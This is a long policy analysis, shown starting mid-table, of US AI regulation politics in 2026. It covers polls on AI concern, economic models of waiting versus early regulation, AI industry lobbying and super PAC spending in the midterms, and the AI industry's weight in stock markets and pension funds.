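| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose sharply in the first half of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and then stayed level for three years while the industry grew enormously. This counts against the view that growth steadily raises alarm. Answers to other questions have changed more. The share of Americans who told Pew they expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63 per cent of 1,001 registered voters polled in December 2025 were extremely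 or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. People who were already uneasy may have become more worried without changing their answer to Pew's broader question.

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right and 2 per cent said it was too slow. In October an AP-NORC poll found 64 per cent answering "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". Pew also recorded 16 per cent who were not sure, whereas the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99 per cent, so the apparent growth in the "about right" and "too slow" groups may come only from the different answer choices.

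Support for government action is just as broad. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 people surveyed in February and March said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". Majorities in both parties said "too little".

Americans also have goals that weigh against strict rules. A September survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. They disagree about who should be in charge, too, with voters in the Fox News poll splitting almost evenly among the technology industry, state governments and Congress.

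### Disliking AI and voting on it

These polls do not show whether AI affects how people vote. In the November 2026 NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. NBC expected the national sample to exceed 75,000 people, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). But CNN's exit poll asked voters for their top concern, and 39 per cent named the economy, 32 per cent democracy, 14 per cent immigration, 8 per cent health care, 4 per cent foreign policy and 3 per cent crime. These early figures add up to 100 per cent, so AI was either missing from the list or chosen by almost nobody.

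CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but most of those who did still voted Republican. Many Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies, but their party also benefited from the president's 38 per cent approval rating, so it is hard to tell how many of those wins were due to AI.

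Voters who dislike AI also need a party that shares their view. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveyed 3,554 adults in July and found that 49 per cent were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 18 per cent for the stock market. However, 51 per cent agreed with neither party on AI policy. That could change quickly if one party adopted the issue, and legislators may act before then. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters after the election that members of Congress would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than they feared pro-AI spending.

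### Whether the anger reaches frontier safety

The main reply to this case is that public attention fades, and that while it lasts it may settle on the wrong questions. Culpepper revisited his argument a decade later in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) and concluded that quiet politics "seems alive and well" even in a period of noisy populism. His contrast between pay and takeovers shows how quiet and noisy politics can coexist, since the same managers faced a noisy issue in pay and a quiet one in takeovers. AI companies could likewise lose a public fight over electricity prices while helping to write the rules for testing new models, a subject that, like takeover law, interests few voters.

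Polls give this reply some support. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos survey on the consequences of AI's growth, 73 per cent of Americans rated the hacking of secure computer systems a "high risk", 65 per cent the loss of many jobs and 33 per cent human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. When voters must choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control, they lean toward economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Asked about each separately, though, about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

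The harder problem is that public anger over one accident may fade before a bill becomes law. A federal bill must pass both the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and opponents can delay it at any stage. Anger about higher electricity costs should last longer because people are billed every month, but legislators can satisfy it by making data centres pay for their own power, without regulating the models. Hacking may be the best hope for people who want frontier rules, because it frightened more people than any other risk in the ABC poll and developers can test a model for hacking ability before releasing it.

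## The case for waiting before regulating

A frightening hack could quickly give legislators the votes for a law on frontier models. Some writers think legislators should be most careful at that moment, because they would be regulating a technology that few of them understand and that may have changed by the time the rules take effect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, is a prominent example. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defends "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new things without prior approval, against what he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

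In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress for a time-limited ban on certain new AI rules at every level of government. He expected the ban to give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and to give officials time to find out which problems deserve a law. Existing law on deceptive practices, civil rights and product recalls would still apply to AI.

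### Aiming at the wrong harm

A legislator who writes a rule before the harm appears has to rely on forecasts, and forecasts of new technologies are often poor. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that for over a decade forecasters kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while it grew by roughly 25 per cent a year.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that regulating systems that do not yet exist has two political drawbacks. First, advocates have to describe a vivid danger to win strict rules, and if that danger does not appear when predicted, officials discount the next warning. He thought this had happened with warnings about AI-designed pathogens, which left some officials more alarmed than later evidence justified. Second, companies face the paperwork at once, so the law gains opponents years before it tangibly improves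 anyone's life. Leicht expected the opponents of SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, to be better organised the next time.

Leicht accepted that the risks were real and objected mainly to the timing. But he listed models that could assist large-scale cyber attacks among the things that did not yet exist, and less than two years later a series of AI-enabled hacks was adding to public concern about the industry. By 2026, a law requiring developers to test for hacking ability would have seemed overdue, though it would have seemed speculative in 2024.

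### Who pays for compliance

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same whatever a company's size. If classifying a product and documenting its risks costs $2 million, that is 20 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million and 0.02 per cent for one with sales of $10 billion. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025) made this point to a House subcommittee with a line from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about how government works, that "paperwork favors the powerful". State laws multiply the cost when they define terms such as "high-risk" or "consequential decision" differently.

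*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites an estimate that a 200 per cent rise in compliance costs could turn a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent. Tripling compliance costs would cut the margin by 20 points only if the start-up was already spending a tenth of its revenue on compliance, which is unusually high.

The measured effects of a real law are smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats studies of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, as the best available estimates of what regulation costs. Frey and Presidente found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored 26 per cent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent because data is a small part of those costs. The most robust finding was that small firms bore the cost, while large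 firms gained from the market concentration that followed.

The GDPR is a data law, so it is only indirect evidence about AI rules. It also imposes broadly similar duties on companies of very different sizes, whereas legislators can reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data-protection act allows. The compliance argument is therefore strong against a uniform law for everyone who builds or uses AI, but much weaker against a law covering a handful of frontier developers. Thierer opposes state rules for those developers as well, but for other reasons. He thinks one large state would set policy for the whole country, and that state officials lack the necessary expertise and classified intelligence.

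Waiting can also hurt small firms. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) found mixed European evidence on regulation and innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about future rules deters investment, especially by smaller firms. A start-up that expects an AI law but cannot predict what it will require gains little from a delay. Uncertainty about general law can have the same effect. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after courts seemed likely to extend product liability.

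### Who writes the early rules

Legislators who act early have few independent experts to consult, so they consult the companies. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, warned in the Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* that the result is "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". A leading developer might, for example, propose that every company pass the safety tests it already runs. The rule would require nothing new of that developer, while a newcomer would have to build a testing department before selling anything.

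This is Stigler's theory applied to safety rules, and Callander's account of how early standards lock in the leaders' designs supports it. But Laye also wrote that whenever he asked who was lobbying for lighter rules, the answer was "the largest firms". If strict rules reliably protected those firms, the firms would be asking for more of them. They may prefer to have no rule, but want to write it if one is coming anyway. A match between a rule and a company's existing practice doesn't prove capture either, since the company may have adopted a sensible test before the government did.

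If officials learn nothing while they wait, the companies will have an even greater advantage in expertise and more money to spend on persuading them. Guerreiro and colleagues found that companies generally have less incentive than society to learn about AI's harms, so a useful learning period would need publicly funded researchers.

Advocates of waiting also fear that a bad rule will be as hard to remove as a bad technology. Their best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board's limits on new airlines, which Congress took about four decades to undo. But legislators can correct a rule more easily before anybody profits from it. For example, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and voted to delay it the following year, before it had taken effect.

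A promise not to regulate can also become entrenched. Thierer offers two precedents for his learning period, and neither was short. In 1998 Congress temporarily barred states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, and in 2016 it made the ban permanent. A 2004 act restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight, and the restraint runs until 2028. Internet and spaceflight companies may well have deserved this treatment.

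### Learning by using AI

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a decision open until more is known. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains it with climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is best when scientists learn slowly and a tipping point may be near.

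Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, built a two-period model in which this reasoning favours letting AI spread. AI brings a benefit *b* for each unit of adoption, but with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If AI is harmful, the government's chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The government gives the second period a fraction *δ* of the weight it gives the first.

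Suppose the government can withdraw AI later. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, which may be a loss. The last term is the benefit of continuing to use AI if it proves harmless. If AI proves harmful, the government withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing.

For illustration, let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and *δ* be 0.9. A government that could never learn anything would allow adoption only if the chance of harm was below 25 per cent. If it learns from use, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because a loss in the first period buys information for the second. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a higher cut-off, but its own payoff formula gives this one.)

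The table gives the best level of first-period adoption in several versions of the model. A figure of 100 per cent means the government should leave the industry alone for now, and anything lower means it should restrict adoption immediately.

| How the government learns | Can it withdraw AI later? | Best adoption if chance of harm is 20% | Best adoption if chance of harm is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
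| It never learns | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 45% |
| From laboratory tests that detect half of harmful cases | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From laboratory tests that detect half of harmful cases | No | 0% | 0% |

The case for waiting is strongest when people learn about AI's effects from its use and the government can withdraw it later. Even if withdrawal is impossible, a government that is slightly pessimistic about AI should allow some adoption to learn more. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, there is much less reason for a quick rollout.

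Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, but less well where people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI might make assessment in schools harder and discourage students, but over several years it might also give them personal tutoring, and a laboratory test can't show how a school system will adjust. He had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyber attacks, and a country can survive a bad period of any of these. The argument is harder to apply to a danger that a country might not survive, or to an ability such as hacking that a developer can test before release. Gans also preferred caution to a free-for-all. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) called for small experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

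### When damage cannot be undone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reached nearly the opposite advice. In their model many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and some sectors might then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology only when

today's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss if the sector is stuck).

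Here *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The argument for delay depends entirely on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, *η* and the right-hand side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

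In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it does, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, which falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years, compared with almost 60 if the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent.

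A technology that improves faster calls for more patience because a more capable system does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. But if the possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, although a gradual rollout is still best.

Companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low. The government has to regulate early to delay adoption in this way.

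Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning and justify experiments in a few sectors. A government should therefore wait to regulate reversible harms that only wide use would reveal, but act early on harms that tests can reveal or that would be permanent and severe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning over time. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Scaling up slowly is valuable because the technology can be halted while it is still small if bad news comes. In their model, the cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much it cares about the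 public. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

### Whether the power to act will last

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can always make breaking the cap ruinously expensive. The government in Gans's model can likewise withdraw AI whenever it learns of harm, though he says the model does not cover the concentration of political power. Callander objects that a government's power to reverse AI adoption declines as the industry grows.

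To include this objection in the example, suppose the government learns from use, but its chance of being able to withdraw AI is 90 per cent when a tenth of the economy has adopted it, 50 per cent when half has, and so on. The best first-period adoption then falls from 100 per cent to 68 per cent if the chance of harm is 20 per cent, and to 54 per cent if it is 27 per cent. These figures are close to those for a government that can never withdraw AI, so a government that expects to lose the political fight should treat adoption as partly permanent.

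Advocates of waiting can reply that governments can postpone detailed rules without postponing legal authority. Thierer told the House subcommittee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give it more authority and money. Leicht would have built institutions first. He argued that the government AI safety institutes founded after 2022 gained expertise and respect while provoking little opposition, because industries organise against binding rules much more than against a new agency. Legislators would then have a credible adviser when a danger became concrete. He conceded that his case is weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly, without smaller accidents as warnings.

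But an adviser cannot stop a company from releasing a model. If the institute has to ask for that power after the danger appears, Congress will vote on it when the industry is at its strongest, and Callander expects the government to lose that vote. The reply works only if legislators grant the power at the start and leave the detailed rules until later.

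## Whether lobbying and election money change AI policy

If Congress has to vote on new powers over AI after a danger has appeared, companies will lobby against the bill, and legislators will wonder who might pay for advertising against them at the next election. Lobbying and election spending are the most visible part of the industry's instrumental power. Disclosure laws make the spending fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether the money changes policy.

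### Federal lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. By POGO's count, the three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

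The growth started from a low base. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI's nearly doubled. Older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's third-quarter spending at $5.9 million.

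| Company | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are among the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies. The seven spent a combined $21.25 million in the second quarter, almost exactly as much as in the first.

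Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported a combined $5.79 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter, about $1.7 million less than POGO's total. Infobae attributes the difference to reporting methods, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare with one another, but they do not explain POGO's higher total. The gap was also about $1.7 million in the second quarter, when the companies reported $4.4 million and POGO's growth rate implies a total of about $6.1 million. This suggests that POGO counts something extra each quarter, perhaps the separate reports of outside lobbying firms. By the companies' own figures, spending rose 31 per cent between the two quarters.

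By either count, these are small sums for companies of this size. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, and could easily have spent ten times as much on lobbying. Its executives may doubt that more lobbying would achieve much, or they may expect to get what they want in other ways.

A rise in lobbying does not mean that companies are winning. POGO linked the increase to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation, and companies lobby hardest when a law they dislike looks likely to pass. A simple comparison of spending with results could therefore find that heavy lobbying goes with stricter rules, even if the lobbying had softened every one of them.

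The filings also list the subjects a company raised but not which side it took. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic, which publicly favours more oversight than most of its rivals do, spent more than OpenAI in both quarters shown above.

### What companies tell regulators

Companies can also influence policy through the information they give officials. Federal agencies write many of the detailed rules that carry out a law, and they must usually publish a draft and consider public comments on it. Legal scholars call it "information capture" when a company gains an advantage by sending regulators so much technical material that few others can answer it.

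Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of capture in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After excluding very short submissions and mass mailings, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. They expected that if capture worked through comments, companies would supply more technical evidence than anyone else. Instead, companies supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal material. Commenters of every type cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

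The result is good evidence against one route to capture. It does not rule out others, because the team counted citations but did not measure their effect on the final rules. Companies also fund academic research, and if a university cites a study that an AI company funded, the company's evidence reaches the agency under the university's name.

Research on other industries has found that companies have more influence over agencies. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. But Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention a comment to help the rule survive a lawsuit. A company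 can therefore get a reply to every objection without changing the rule.

### The crypto model

The AI industry copied its election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake is a crypto super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In 2024 it opposed Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and claimed credit when he lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to allies or possible allies in both parties.

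The threat of election spending matters more than its effect on any single race. A super PAC with $100 million can't defeat every legislator who favours regulation, but each of them may worry about being targeted.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its main backers were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money, says the network shares a strategist with Fairshake. The network has separate arms that support Democrats and Republicans, and an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Its main aim is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

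Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, launched a few months later to oppose it. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The industry's money therefore went to both sides of the argument about regulation.

The advertisements often had little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one, on which Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000, that promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned only his support for technology investment to "defeat China". In Illinois, the AI and crypto groups ran advertisements for Democrats that promised to fight President Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Candidates who win this way know which groups paid for the advertisements, even though voters have expressed no opinion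 on AI.

### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June 2026 he sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan and lost. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, its entire budget for attacking candidates in federal races, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

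Leading the Future's opponents had nearly twice as much money in this race, so money alone cannot explain the result. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future changed the result, it kept an experienced author of AI legislation out of Congress but did not clearly gain a friendlier vote in his place.

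Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million, NDTV Profit reported. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

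Other state legislators may still have concluded that sponsoring an AI law is politically risky. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, was not deterred. He attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### The November results

Both networks largely stayed out of close races in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future then made one large exception, when its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

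Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California and can now propose federal ones.

Fairshake did much worse. It spent heavily to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combined crypto and AI spending and found that the groups' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio. The tally also combines AI groups with opposing aims, so Rutinel's win counts as a success for AI money even though the money behind him came from people who want stricter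 regulation.

### Why the totals differ

Published spending totals for the AI groups range from $27 million to $79 million because they cover different groups, stages of the election and kinds of spending.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | TechCrunch |
| $37.3 million | Leading the Future, direct spending on federal races | Citation Needed |
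| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole election | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries | Sledge |
| Over $63 million | Public First, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

The two lowest figures for Leading the Future, from TechCrunch and Citation Needed, are consistent. TechCrunch's figure, which UA.News repeats in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, covers only primaries. Adding the estimate of about $10 million that Stan cites for the general election gives almost exactly the $37.3 million that Citation Needed counted from federal filings.

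NDTV Profit's figure of at least $54 million, from a syndicated story, is about $17 million higher and probably includes money that a count of federal races leaves out. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. The network had raised $80.8 million and ended with just over $20 million, so it paid out around $60 million. Some of this money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis, says the group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog considers this a breach of disclosure rules.

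Subtracting TechCrunch's figure from Sledge's leaves about $23 million for Public First's spending in primaries. Public First's own total of $63 million is harder to reconcile with the federal filings, because if all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races, those other than Leading the Future spent about $42 million. Public First may be counting work by its nonprofits and transfers, such as the $3 million it gave to a committee supporting Wiener, but its total is unverified.

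These totals leave out what the same donors gave elsewhere. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). That is more than twice the $50 million they gave Leading the Future. Gifts to a party or a president's allies might win more goodwill in the executive branch than advertisements in congressional races, but election results would not show it.

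### Why win rates prove little

Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 per cent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) sorted these races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

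A group's win rate mostly reflects which candidates it chose to back. Suppose, using invented odds, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have an even chance. It should expect about 43 wins out of 48 even if its money does nothing. Leading the Future, which spread its money among many candidates in safe seats, had a similar record of 41 wins out of 48.

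The results in close races do not prove that the money is useless, either. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters were also angry about the cost of living and a war with Iran. *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates* (data4democracy, 2026) found that the size of Democratic gains depended mainly on the partisan make-up of each district. Half of Leading the Future's direct spending supported Republicans, so many of its candidates were likely to do badly whatever it spent. Groups also tend to send late money to a friendly candidate who is slipping, as Leading the Future did with Graham. This makes it look less effective than it is.

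Money may matter more in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters often know little about any of them. Leading the Future gave this as its reason for concentrating on primaries, and crypto groups did better there than in November. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million was on the winning side. But they also spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in Illinois and failed. And groups that back strong candidates early will look influential in primaries too, even if their money didn't change the result.

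### From a seat in Congress to a vote

Even when a super PAC helps a candidate win, it may not get the policy it wanted. After accepting Leading the Future's support, Donalds backed the kind of state AI rules its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million of support, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000, took a position close to the group's, but he may have held it anyway. If a group supports candidates who already agree with it, many of those who win will vote as it wishes, whether or not the money changed anyone's mind.

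The US Chamber of Commerce has a poor record when it lacks public support, which gives some reason to doubt that AI companies can win votes on prominent questions with money alone. Money could have more influence on questions that get little public attention, such as the definition of a frontier model.

The best argument that the industry has influence is that it often only needs to stop a bill. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents can therefore block a bill with 41 of the 100 senators, and may win concessions with fewer.

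But Leading the Future's main goal, preempting state AI laws, also requires a federal law, so 41 senators can block it while the states keep passing laws. The industry can therefore use its money more effectively to prevent a strict federal law than to remove state ones. A company that could live with the state laws already in force might accept this result, but Leading the Future raised its money to change it.

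White thinks much of the crypto groups' power in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and their defeats in 2026 greatly weakened it. If she is right, AI money will also frighten fewer legislators in the next Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still plans to spend again in 2028.

None of this spending data links a payment to a change in a bill. To establish that link, a researcher would need to compare legislators who were similar before the money arrived and differed only in whether a super PAC supported or threatened them. Earlier drafts, committee amendments and the views each legislator expressed before the campaign would be more informative than final votes, because a lobbyist's greatest success may be keeping a clause from reaching a vote. Deterrence would be even harder to measure,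 because a legislator who decides not to sponsor an AI bill leaves no record of the decision.

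## Whether investors and economic growth protect the industry

A legislator who doesn't fear a super PAC may still hesitate to pass a law that would lower share prices. Tens of millions of Americans own part of the AI industry through retirement accounts and pension funds, and spending on data centres helps keep the economy growing. Officials know this without lobbyists telling them, so this form of structural power leaves few traces in the public record.

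### How much of the market is AI

There is no official list of AI companies, so estimates of their share of the stock market depend on which companies are counted. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) put 41 AI-related companies at 48.68 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Bianco, who writes a market-research newsletter, took the classification from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan. It covers 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Bianco also compared AI with earlier booms and found that only the nineteenth-century railways took up a larger share of the market.

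That figure is on the high side, because it counts a company's whole value even if much of its income comes from advertising, online shopping or household electricity. CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026) reported a narrower measure. The technology sector made up more than 35 per cent of the index on 5 November, which was above its peak share in the internet bubble of 2000 even after a month of falling prices. But this measure leaves out Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta, which the index puts in other sectors although all three spend heavily on data centres. Nvidia alone was 8 per cent of the index in October, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.

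Public pension funds, which pay the retirement benefits of state and local employees, hold a lot of AI shares. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) used securities filings from 23 of the largest funds and found at least 8.6 per cent of their assets in 50 AI-related companies. The filings omit private investments and shares that outside managers buy for the funds, so the true figure is higher. Randazzo, in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*, explains that few funds chose to bet on AI, but AI companies came to dominate the market they were already investing in. Staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund realised only in 2026 how concentrated it had become.

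| Measure | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 AI-related companies, share of S&P 500 | 48.68% | October 2026 | Bianco, market newsletter |
| Technology sector, share of S&P 500 | Over 35% | 5 November 2026 | CNA, news report |
| Nvidia, share of S&P 500 | 8% | October 2026 | Common Dreams, advocacy news site |
| 50 AI-related companies, share of assets at 23 public pension funds | At least 8.6% | First quarter of 2026 | Equable Institute, think tank using official filings |
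| AI exposure of the Los Angeles County fund | 8–19% | July 2026 | Randazzo, citing the fund's staff |

The institute has since raised its estimate to between 9 and 11 per cent of assets as of June, according to CNA's *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure*.

Equable estimates that American public pension plans hold $513 billion to $642 billion in these companies. If the companies lost half their value, the plans would lose roughly $260 billion to $320 billion, which would increase their $1.13 trillion shortfall by about a quarter. The plans would still owe the same benefits, so state and local governments would have to contribute more just as the falling market reduced their income and capital gains tax receipts.

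### Spending and growth

The "wealth effect" is the change in household spending that follows a change in the value of what people own. Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, estimated that Nvidia's first losses in the autumn of 2026 cost American households about $240 billion. Common Dreams applied the same rough method to the $1.5 trillion that Nvidia had lost by 20 November and got about $1.2 trillion, or $9,200 per household.

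Households would cut their spending by far less than that. If they spend three cents less a year for each dollar lost, a common assumption, a loss of $1.2 trillion reduces annual spending by $36 billion, or about a tenth of one per cent of the American economy. A fall in Nvidia alone is therefore a small economic problem. If it set off a wider crash that cost households ten times as much, spending would fall by more than one per cent of the economy, enough to worry any government.

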